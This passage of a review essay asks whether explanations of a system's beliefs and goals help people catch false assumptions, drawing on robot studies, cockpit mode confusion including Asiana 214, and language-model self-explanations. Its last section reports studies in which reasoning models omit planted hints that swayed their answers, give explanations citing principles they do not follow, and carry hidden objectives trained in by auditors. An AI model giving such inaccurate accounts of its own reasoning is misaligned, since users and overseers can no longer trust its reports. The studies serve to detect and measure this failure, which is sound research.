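Participants found the two versions that reported the swap easier to understand and predict overall, and better at helping them understand what had changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that such a robot reduces false beliefs, but they relied on ratings and did not measure those beliefs afterwards. These ratings have the same weakness as the usefulness ratings discussed earlier. At the start, they had asked everyone where the toys were, as an attention check. Repeating that question at the end would have shown who now knew about the swap.

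Both experiments dealt with mistakes about where things are. Someone who learns that the ball has moved has corrected a belief about the ball, but may still be wrong about what the robot can see or what it wants. A review of robots that reason about human beliefs, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that none of the studies it covered had used criteria designed for evaluating explanations.

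### What a valid test would need

No one appears to have tested directly whether explaining a robot's beliefs or goals makes people notice a false assumption about them. An experimenter could do this with the cart and the glass door by asking participants, before any explanation, what they think the cart has detected and why it has stopped. A robot might eventually estimate such assumptions itself, which is the aim of *Estimating and Influencing User Mental Models of a Robot's Perceptual Capabilities* (2020), but an experimenter can ask participants directly. Being asked might itself make people reconsider, as it seems to have done for the participant who wondered about the lyrics, so another group should receive the explanation without being asked beforehand.

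Some of the assumptions should be true. In half of the trials, the cart would have detected the nurse and be letting her pass, and in the other half it would have missed her. The stop would look the same in both. Otherwise, an explanation that made people doubt everything would seem to be a success. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a user trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds 60 or 90 per cent of the time. A simple score for detection allows for this:

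D = P(says "I was wrong" | was wrong) − P(says "I was wrong" | was right)

If 70 per cent of mistaken participants say they were wrong after one explanation, but so do 50 per cent of those who were right, D is 0.2. If the figures after another explanation are 50 and 10 per cent, D is 0.4. Fewer people would notice their mistake after the second explanation, but D would be higher because participants would be much better at telling true assumptions from false ones.

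The test also needs control messages of equal length, to show whether mentioning beliefs and goals makes a difference. Each of these messages is 15 words long in the trials where the cart has missed the nurse.

| Message | Mentions beliefs and goals? | Explains the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| "The cart believes there is a wall here and wants another route to its charger." | Yes | Yes |
| "The stored map marks a wall here and the software is recalculating the charger route." | No | Yes |
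| "The cart weighs ninety kilograms when empty and carries clean linen to six different wards." | No | No |

If the message about beliefs helped people more than the one about the map and software, the difference would be due to the wording. If both helped equally, and more than the message about the cart's weight, the benefit would come from the facts they contain. The experimenter could add a message that the cart has detected nobody, to see how much it helps to address the mistake directly.

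After the message, the experimenter should first record what participants do, such as whether they reach for the door handle. The experimenter should then ask whether they had been wrong about anything the cart knew or wanted, and finally repeat the original questions. These steps separately measure decision, detection and revision, and their results can conflict, as they may have for Callaghan and colleagues' teachers. Asking again a week later would show whether the correction lasts.

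Such an experiment would need many more participants than most of those above, because only people who hold the false assumption can discover that it is false. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share who notice, with 80 per cent power, takes about 90 mistaken participants per message. If 40 per cent of people assume that the cart has seen the nurse when it has not, the experiment would need about 225 participants per message in those trials.

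## Evidence from cockpits, control stations and automated cars

The nurse has had no training on the linen cart and sees at most a few words on its screen. Airline pilots train on their automation and have displays that show its status throughout the flight, but they still make false assumptions about what it will do, sometimes with fatal results. Researchers have tried to help pilots and operators of unmanned vehicles with displays that show what the automation is trying to achieve.

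### Mode confusion in the cockpit

An autopilot has several modes, which differ in their targets and in how they control the aircraft. A pilot who is wrong about the active mode will probably be wrong about what the aircraft does next. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) describes a typical case of mode confusion. A pilot selects an altitude and the aircraft climbs towards it. If the automation switches to another mode on the way, the aircraft will instead level off at an altitude stored in its flight computer. The climb can look the same in both modes, so the pilot may not discover the mistake until the aircraft levels off too early or fails to level off at all.

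Pilots often report such surprises. As Feary and colleagues recount, Wiener (1989) surveyed almost 300 pilots about the Boeing 757. About 55 per cent agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and about 30 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1992) put the same statements to pilots of the Airbus A320, and 67 per cent agreed with the first and 40 per cent with the second. The Airbus pilots said that they could not picture the vertical path the aircraft was flying and had difficulty predicting it. People are surprised only by mistakes they notice, so these surveys miss any false assumptions the pilots never discovered.

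Incident reports give some evidence of what causes these surprises. Vakil and colleagues found 184 reports of them, filed by US crews between 1990 and 1994. In 20 per cent, the crew had failed to detect or anticipate a change of mode, and in 18 per cent they did not know enough about the system. In 46 per cent, a pilot had entered the flight plan incorrectly. A crew that has entered the wrong waypoint is wrong about the automation's goal, even though the crew set that goal.

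*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) shows how long such a mistake can go unnoticed. Working airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator, using a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter triggered a mode that holds a chosen vertical speed instead, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this until the aircraft was well off its intended path. Because the researchers had arranged the mode change, they knew what these pilots wrongly assumed. With so few pilots, the true share who would miss the change could be from about 55 to 95 per cent.

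### The autothrottle on Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by the South Korean airline Asiana struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarises the findings of its investigation in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

The aircraft was too high as it neared the runway, so the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected. Less than a minute earlier, the pilot had selected 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. He had apparently forgotten this, according to the NTSB's Bramble, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

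The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The pilot flying was therefore wrong twice about what the automation was set to do.

| | Flight level change | Autothrottle |
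|---|---|---|
| What he assumed | It would take the aircraft down. | It would maintain the approach speed. |
| What it was doing | Climbing to 3,000 feet | Not controlling speed |
| How the mistake showed | The aircraft began to climb. | The speed fell below the approach speed. |
| When he or the crew reacted | Very quickly | Too late to recover |

He reacted to the climb because it was the opposite of what he wanted. The mistake about the autothrottle was harder to notice, because the aircraft had to slow down for landing anyway. At 500 feet, it had just slowed to the correct 137 knots and was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute. The crew became aware that they were too low and too slow at about 200 feet, some 15 seconds later at that rate. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. Until those last seconds, the autothrottle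 would have looked much the same whether or not it was controlling speed, just as the cart looks the same whether or not it has seen the nurse.

Reading the word HOLD might not have corrected the pilot's false assumption. He told investigators he believed the autothrottle was "always working" even in that mode, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). A message such as "Autothrottle not controlling speed" would have directly contradicted that belief.

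Roger Cox, who investigated operational factors for the NTSB, writes that all three pilots in the cockpit expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the selected speed. The aircraft had a feature that could engage the autothrottle when the speed fell too low, but it did not work in HOLD. AIN's *Asiana 214* explains that turning off both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, would have restored speed control. The crew never had both off at once. To predict what the autothrottle would do, the pilot flying would have had to know this rule and keep track of a switch on his colleague's side.

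He may even have been told that the autothrottle would not re-engage from HOLD. Two pilots who had taken a class with him that April said an instructor had specifically told them this, UPI reports. But the NTSB's Sumwalt complained that the documentation never made it clear, according to AOPA, the American pilots' association. Despite the publicity after the crash, a 777 captain who was asked about the feature four years later gave the wrong answer, someone who took part in the investigation recalls in an article from Informa Markets. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that telling pilots a general rule in a classroom may not be enough to correct them in flight.

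A better message might not have saved the aircraft. The NTSB lists the automation's complexity and poor description as a contributing factor that made mode error more likely. It also lists fatigue, inadequate supervision and poor communication as contributing factors. The crew failed to monitor their airspeed, which their instruments showed throughout, so they could have missed another message too. Bramble told the Flight Safety Foundation that investigators considered the crew's failure to detect the pilot's error important in its own right.

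### A display of what the aircraft is trying to do

Fifteen years before the crash, Feary and colleagues had tested a remedy on another airliner, the MD-11. Its pilots read the active modes from a row of labels called the flight mode annunciator. These labels described how the automation controlled the aircraft, but pilots had to work out what it was trying to achieve. The researchers traced this to older aircraft, whose pilots chose the targets and modes themselves and so did not need them displayed. On the MD-11, software made these choices using 289 rules, but the label design had hardly changed.

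They compared two situations in which the aircraft descends with its engines at idle and controls its speed with the angle of its nose. In the first, the aircraft has had to fly past the point where it should have started down, so it descends faster than usual to get back to its ideal path. In the second, the computer has calculated a path that is too steep, and the automation holds a steady speed until the path flattens out and meets the aircraft.

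| | Descending late | Path too steep |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Return to the path quickly | Hold the speed until the path meets the aircraft |
| Old labels | 355 knots, PITCH, IDLE | 340 knots, PITCH, IDLE |
| New labels | 355 knots, LATE DESCENT | 340 knots, DESCENT OVERSPEED |

On the old display, only the target speed differed. The new labels show what the automation is doing and suggest why. A trained pilot who sees "Late descent" knows that the aircraft has passed the ideal descent point and is trying to catch up, so it may miss an altitude limit further along the route. The label conveys something close to a belief and a goal, although pilots have to learn what it means.

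To test the new labels, the researchers had 27 MD-11 pilots fly a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. One group used the old display without extra training. A second group used the old display after a computer course of about two hours on how the automation guides climbs and descents. The third group took the same course, illustrated with the new labels, and flew with the new display. The researchers stopped the simulator at eight points and asked the pilots what the aircraft was doing, what its targets were and what would happen next. The pilots also used a cardboard model to predict the next set of labels.

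| Correct answers | Old display | Old display and course | New display and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Current behaviour and targets combined | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Next behaviour and targets combined | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Next labels on the display | 79% | 86% | 91% |

The pilots with the new display did best on every measure, despite having the least experience of the aircraft. They had flown it for 604 hours on average, compared with 1,022 in the group that only took the course and 1,672 in the group that had neither. Their current behaviour scores were significantly higher than those of the group that had neither, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the course.

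Comparing the two trained groups gives a better idea of what the display contributed. Their scores on current behaviour differ by 13 points. If each group had nine pilots who answered at all eight stops, and all answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −1 to 27 points. A single pilot's answers are probably related, so the real uncertainty is larger. Pilots with the new display predicted the next labels significantly better than those who had only the course, but their task was easier. They had to predict one description in ordinary English, which counted twice in their score, while pilots with the old display had to predict two control modes.

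Feary and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaires also favoured the new display, because they used the same names as the display for the aircraft's behaviour. The researchers left the screen on, so a pilot asked about current behaviour could copy the answer from it. Pilots with the new display still got these questions wrong about one time in six. Questions about the next situation are a better test of understanding, since the screen did not show the answer. On those, pilots with the new display scored only 6 points higher than pilots who had only taken the course.

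The pilots liked the display and said it made them more confident in their understanding. But several wanted the old information about whether thrust or the angle of the nose was controlling their speed. The designers had assumed that the new description made this information redundant. A label that names only the goal can therefore leave out facts that experts use.

The experiment comes closer than most to measuring false attributions, because the researchers asked pilots what the aircraft was doing rather than whether they found the display useful. But pilots with the new labels saw them from the start of the flight, so the labels, if they worked, may have prevented false assumptions rather than helped pilots detect them. To study detection, the researchers would have had to let pilots form a false assumption with the old labels and then switch to the new ones.

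### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

Operators of unmanned vehicles often supervise software that proposes a plan and waits for approval. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes what such software should show operators. Its model draws on the framework behind BDI agents and on a theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. The model sorts information about a system into three levels, which the last column applies to the linen cart.

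| Level | What the operator learns about the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Going to the charger. Finding another route." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account | "The map marks a wall here." |
| 3 | What it predicts, including the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Arriving in five to seven minutes." |

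A belief-and-goal explanation spans two levels. The cart's goal belongs to level 1, while the belief that made it turn round belongs to level 2, along with any other reasoning about the route. "No person detected" would presumably belong to level 1, as part of the cart's current state. An experiment that compares whole levels therefore cannot show which of these statements caused any difference it finds.

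Chen and colleagues describe a display that could correct an operator's assumption. In their example, the software sends a distant vehicle to a target even though another is closer, and the operator may think the software has made a mistake. On the proposed map, vehicles that can arrive sooner have larger icons, and vehicles better equipped for the task have more solid ones. The operator can then see that the closer vehicle lacks the necessary equipment. The map explains the choice without a sentence about beliefs or goals.

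They also planned a robot for infantry squads that would report gaps in its information. If it had to cross an area without information about where to shelter from enemy fire, it would alert the operator. The nurse would benefit from a cart that reported such gaps. However, the robot can report only the gaps that its software can recognise, and the cart's software does not detect that the cart has missed anyone.

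The model is meant to help operators rely on a system appropriately. Chen and colleagues add that operators who override bad advice must also choose something better. They say that greater transparency won't always raise trust, and that trust should fall if the extra information shows that the system is unreliable.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) reports a test of three levels of transparency. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each level. The agent was wrong in three of the eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

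This is promising evidence that explanations can help people make decisions, but very different patterns of reliance can produce the same overall score. A participant who accepted the main plan every time would be right in five of the eight missions. So would one who rejected two of the three bad plans but also two of the five good ones. Judging reliance therefore requires looking at good and bad plans separately.

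The rise in trust is also hard to interpret, because the agent was wrong equally often at every level. The extra information made participants' trust more accurate if they had trusted the agent too little to begin with, but less accurate if they had already trusted it about the right amount.

The study cannot isolate the effect of stating the agent's goals or intentions because it had no version without that information. The agent proposed plans in every mission, and proposed actions are part of level 1, so participants always had at least some level 1 information. The three versions appear to have been cumulative, adding reasoning and then predictions to the basic information. If so, the improvement shows that these additions helped people who could already see what the agent intended.

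As with the teachers in the card game, choosing well does not show that anyone noticed a false assumption. Suppose the agent recommends the fastest boat, but the commander has asked for a quiet approach. A participant could reject the plan because the boat is noisy, without realising that the agent has not taken the commander's message into account.

Related research supports the same conclusion, though much of it comes from the people who developed these displays. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that transparency improved team performance and helped people calibrate their trust in two systems, one for soldiers working with a ground robot and one for managing several vehicles. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding information about uncertainty did not raise trust further,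 and that transparency need not increase workload.

People may sometimes need a measure of how reliable a system's information is, rather than an account of its reasoning. The 2014 report by Chen and colleagues describes a study of automated air traffic control by Bass and colleagues (2013). Showing people how noisy the speed and heading data were helped more than showing them the system's estimate of a probability, even when the estimate came with the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected paths to the display brought no significant gain. In the cart example, the nurse might learn more from "Map not checked since March" than from a careful explanation of how the cart chose its route.

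### Explaining what a car was doing

Many people who ride in automated cars will know as little about the cars' software as the nurse knows about the cart's. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) studied which explanations of a car's behaviour people give and prefer. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car turns a corner and stops for pedestrians. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child then emerges from behind a truck.

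The researchers first had 54 people write about seven of the animations each. Half read that the blue vehicle was a self-driving car, and the others that it was just a car. For each animation, they described what the car did, explained why it did this to reach its goal, explained what had influenced it, and described changes to the scene that would have made it act differently, which the researchers call counterfactual answers. Another 382 people each rated 13 of the answers about a single animation, excluding the plain descriptions of what the car did. They rated whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and the researchers averaged these scores into a measure of quality. The raters also scored whether the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

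| Advantage over counterfactual answers | Quality (95% interval) | Judging when to trust the car (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about influences | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Answers about the goal | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |

Writers asked about the car's goal therefore gave no better answers than writers asked what had influenced it. Both groups did better than the writers who gave counterfactual answers, but those writers had to invent changes to the scene, and the raters then judged their answers as explanations of what the car had actually done.

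Gyevnar and colleagues put more weight on what the answers contained, because people mixed different kinds of explanation whatever question they were asked. Of the 986 explanations, 73 per cent contained at least two kinds. Even among the plain descriptions, 38 per cent included words that suggest a purpose, such as "waited to". After controlling for other features, the best predictor of both quality and trust was how much raters thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions.

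That result depends on the statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.31 with mentions of goals and 0.32 with mentions of the road layout or traffic laws. Each feature alone accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. The people who mentioned goals may also have written better explanations in other ways, because the study did not test the same explanation with and without its goal.

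Telling writers that the vehicle was self-driving made no difference to the ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people are equally happy with explanations in terms of goals for human drivers and for automated cars. However, they varied the description of the vehicle only for the writers. The raters' questions, as printed in the paper, refer to a self-driving car throughout, so the raters do not seem to have compared human drivers with automated ones. The finding shows that writers explain both in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence of what readers will accept.

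The explanations also came from people who had watched an animation, not from a car's software, so there were no system beliefs to check them against. For the scene with the ball, a writer might explain that the car braked because it expected a child to follow. Many readers would find that satisfying because they would expect a child too. But a real car might brake because it had detected an obstacle, without representing a child at all. The reader would then be wrong about what the car can anticipate, and could rely on it to anticipate a child at the next parked truck even if no ball appeared.

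Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that mention goals help people predict a car's behaviour, but they point to earlier studies in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict simpler systems. One such system decided whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and a counterfactual explanation stated how much less the person would have had to drink to be under it. Such an explanation reveals which inputs affect the system's decision. The explanation "I would have driven on if the map showed a door" might similarly help the nurse find the cart's mistake, even if she preferred to read about the charger.

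In a car, an explanation can also be comforting without making driving safer. Another of the animations shows the blue car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view. "Waiting until the road is clear" might reassure a passenger, who has nothing to do, but a driver who is supposed to take over when necessary has to know whether the car has also detected the cyclist beside it. To find out whether an explanation helps that driver, an experimenter would have to record takeovers both when the car had missed the cyclist and when it had not. The people in this study only watched and gave ratings, so their preferences are evidence of which explanations people find agreeable, not of which would make driving safer.

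### Answering questions and keeping watch

The MD-11 pilots answered questions while the simulator stood still, so they had time to look at the labels and a reason to think about them. The Asiana crew had neither, and nobody asked them what the autothrottle was doing. Such a question can prompt people to use the information in front of them, as it did for the participant who wondered about song lyrics. The pilots' scores may therefore overstate how much the new display would help in flight.

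Pilots may not watch the mode labels either. Before their experiment, Feary and colleagues surveyed 203 MD-11 pilots. Only 59 per cent said they always or usually used the labels to monitor the aircraft's vertical guidance, while 98 per cent said they always or usually used the speed display to check the automation's target speed. Fewer than a quarter thought their training had covered the labels adequately. Placing a short statement of the goal beside an instrument that pilots already check might help them more than rewording the statement, although neither the survey nor the experiment tested this.

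Combining the two cockpit experiments would test more directly whether pilots notice a false assumption. Pilots would select one mode, an experimenter would trigger another, and the display would show either the usual label or a statement of the automation's current goal. The experimenter would know which assumption was false and could record when each pilot noticed. If about a sixth of pilots noticed in time with the usual labels, as in Johnson and Pritchett's study, the experiment would need about 30 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to one half. Each pilot could probably take part in only one trial, because a pilot who has been surprised once will watch the display more closely.

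## Language models that explain their own beliefs and goals

In the cockpit experiments, the researchers could check which mode the automation was in, so they knew when a pilot was wrong about it. The linen cart's software, like any BDI agent, records the belief and goal behind each action, but a large language model keeps no such record. It repeatedly calculates a likely next word, using billions of numbers set by training on vast amounts of text.

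Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot how to restart the cart, and it tells her to hold down the green button. She assumes it has information about this make of cart, but it is repeating common advice about another manufacturer's machines. If she asks why it recommended the button, it may write that the instruction comes from the manual, but nobody can check this by looking up a line in its program. People have to infer what the model believes or aims at from one of three kinds of evidence.

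| Evidence | What it consists of | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's account of itself | Its reply when someone asks why it gave an answer | The reply may give a plausible reason that played no part in the answer. |
| Its chain of thought | The reasoning it writes out before it answers | The text may leave out something that affected the answer. |
| Measurements of its internal activity | The numbers it computes while processing text, and an interpretation of them | The interpretation may pick up an idea that is present but made no difference. |

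The nurse can ask for the model's account of itself and may be able to read some of its chain of thought, but only researchers with access to the network can measure its activity.

### What would count as a belief

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model search its activity for a pattern that separates the sentences it treats as true from those it treats as false. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for calling such a pattern a belief. The pattern should mostly mark true sentences as true (accuracy). It should be consistent, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true (coherence). It should work across different subjects, such as hospital equipment and geography (uniformity). The model should also use the pattern to produce its output (use).

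Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. They expect many patterns in a model to be roughly coherent, even across a wide range of sentences. For example, a pattern that tracked a story character's beliefs would be coherent, but nobody should take it for the model's own view. Uniformity helps because a pattern that works everywhere could reveal what the model believes about untested subjects. They expect real models to meet the uniformity condition only partly.

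These conditions may be too strict. On Dennett's view, a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour, so failing to find one uniform pattern would not show that a model has no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. Their conditions suit someone who wants to measure beliefs, but a model could fail them and still be worth describing in terms of beliefs.

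A model's answers may also depend too much on wording for it to have settled beliefs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a computer program containing a function that picks a random whole number. The function takes two values called "max" and "min", but the names are misleading, because it adds the second value to a random number below the first. Given 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

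If Gemma believed that the function stops at 9, renaming the values should not have removed the belief. A different attribution fits both results: Gemma relies on names to work out what code does. We can therefore still describe Gemma in terms of beliefs despite this kind of instability. But a programmer who assumed that Gemma had followed the arithmetic would be wrong, and would need the second version of the program to find out.

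### Reasons that the model leaves out

Researchers can plant a clue that they know can affect a model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they gave two early models example questions whose right answer was always "(A)". Such clues reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of 13 tasks, but the models' written reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers and did not mention the clues.

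The models in that study wrote out their reasoning because the researchers prompted them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, each pointing to a particular option. If a model switched to that option when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Someone reading reasoning that didn't mention the hint would usually have assumed that the model had worked out the answer from what it knew about the subject.

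These rates come from models of early 2025 and do not apply to current ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that planted hints influence newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. A good result on hint tests may also mean little for other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method from Hase and Potts (2026) that produced a gain of 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

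### Predicting a model from its explanation

Nobody can check an explanation against a record of the model's reasons, so researchers instead test whether people can use it to predict the model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, someone reads a question and an explanation and predicts the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, they see the question, the answer and the explanation, and predict how the model will answer an altered question. For example, a chatbot that says it recommended the green button because of the cart's manual should give different advice if the nurse names a cart whose manual gives different instructions.

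Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the counterfactual test to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. They asked how well people could infer a model's answers to other questions from its explanation, and found that explanations that seemed more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions. They did not measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues note, so the test could not show how much the explanation contributed.

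Mayne and colleagues added that comparison and applied the test to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on real data, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. The researchers then chose another case from the same data that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five other language models predicted the answer to this second case, with and without the explanation. No people took part. The researchers scored each explanation by the share of possible improvement that it achieved:

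gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models, and by subject from 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about car crashes to 43 per cent for diabetes.

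These averages include cases, between 5 and 15 per cent depending on the model, in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and said that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who believed the explanation would have wrongly assumed that the model followed this principle.

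Some predictions are wrong because a model sometimes answers the same question differently. To measure this effect, the researchers had two of the models answer the same questions repeatedly. Always predicting each model's most common answer would have achieved gains of 78 and 91 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the actual explanations. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the explanations' shortfall.

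### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

An explanation could improve predictions without drawing on self-knowledge, because a well-informed outsider might guess the same reasons. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model with special access to itself should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Mayne and colleagues applied this idea to explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, then measured again how much predictions improved.

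| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did in every family, even when the other models were more capable. The differences were statistically reliable but small. Between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of what the predictors learned could have come from another model.

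Mayne and colleagues treat the remaining difference as evidence of introspection. Part of it could arise because the models can see their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models also showed an advantage, and they don't write any reasoning before answering. Still, a model could have this advantage without introspection. If training has made it give great weight to chest pain, that tendency will affect both its diagnoses and what it writes about diagnosing heart disease. Its explanation would then predict its later answers better than an outsider's explanation would.

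Training can make models better at predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to say whether a change to a question would change their answer, after running experiments to find out whether it did. The models improved on new behaviours, on questions from a different source, and on planted hints, which had not appeared in their training. The researchers do not claim that this involves introspection. Training models to explain their behaviour in open-ended terms gave mixed results. That skill would be more useful to the nurse, because she could ask whether the chatbot's advice would change for a different make of cart only if she had already thought that the make might matter.

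### When the predictors are people

The evidence that explanations help people is much weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of general-knowledge questions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to ask about a sports car. Participants predicted once after seeing only GPT-4's original answer, and again after also seeing its explanation.

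Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the accuracy gain as modest but measurable. If all 700 predictions at each stage were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 7 percentage points, so the explanations may have had no effect on accuracy. No group reconsidered the question without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from considering it a second time.

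Participants' comments suggest that they could use an explanation when it stated a general rule that also covered the altered question, such as which children receive free school lunches. They struggled when the alteration involved something the explanation had not mentioned. The nurse would have this difficulty with "The manual recommends the green button", because it doesn't show whether the chatbot knows which cart she has.

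Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These figures cover explanations from three models, whereas the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The language models also appear to have been allowed to decline to guess, so their accuracy may have risen partly because they answered more often. On the yes-or-no questions that people had also judged, the model's prediction matched the person's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Results from model predictors, including those of Mayne and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to what people will learn from explanations.

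People also have to judge how likely a model's answers are to be correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to do this and compared their judgements with the model's internal confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Their judgements also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

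The researchers then reworded the explanations so that the certainty they expressed matched the model's internal confidence. This narrowed both gaps. For the nurse, "I'm not sure, but try the green button" could be more useful than any reason for choosing it, because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot knows her cart.

This is the most encouraging result here for the proposed remedy, because it concerns people's assumptions about what a system knows. The method combines a measurement from inside the model with a simple change to what the user reads. It depends on how well the model's internal confidence tracks its accuracy, so a model that is confident when wrong would still mislead people. People could also have judged the answers better without realising that they had trusted the model too much before.

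### Looking inside the model

Researchers could perhaps avoid the problems with a model's own words by interpreting its internal activity directly. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this on examples of everyday behaviour. They first ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had another model look for unexpected responses. An AI agent then investigated each of these responses by changing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. This is how the researchers learned about Gemma and the misleading names. In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love" in place of "I'm hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

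The researchers turned the experiments into true and false claims about which changes would matter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then used the original conversation to judge each claim, with or without one of the tools.

| Tool | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of the features active at a chosen point in the text, each with a short description |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A description in ordinary language of the activity at that point |
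| Activation oracle | Answers to questions about the activity in a chosen passage |

None of the tools improved predictions by Claude or by models from two other companies. The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the idea that the researchers had changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. When a change did affect the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly named the change as a cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

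The predictors were again language models, which may already have inferred most of what could be learned from the conversation. The same kinds of tools had also helped in earlier tests, in which an auditor had to discover a hidden objective or secret that researchers had trained into a model. A tool that can detect such a secret may still be unable to explain an ordinary mistake.

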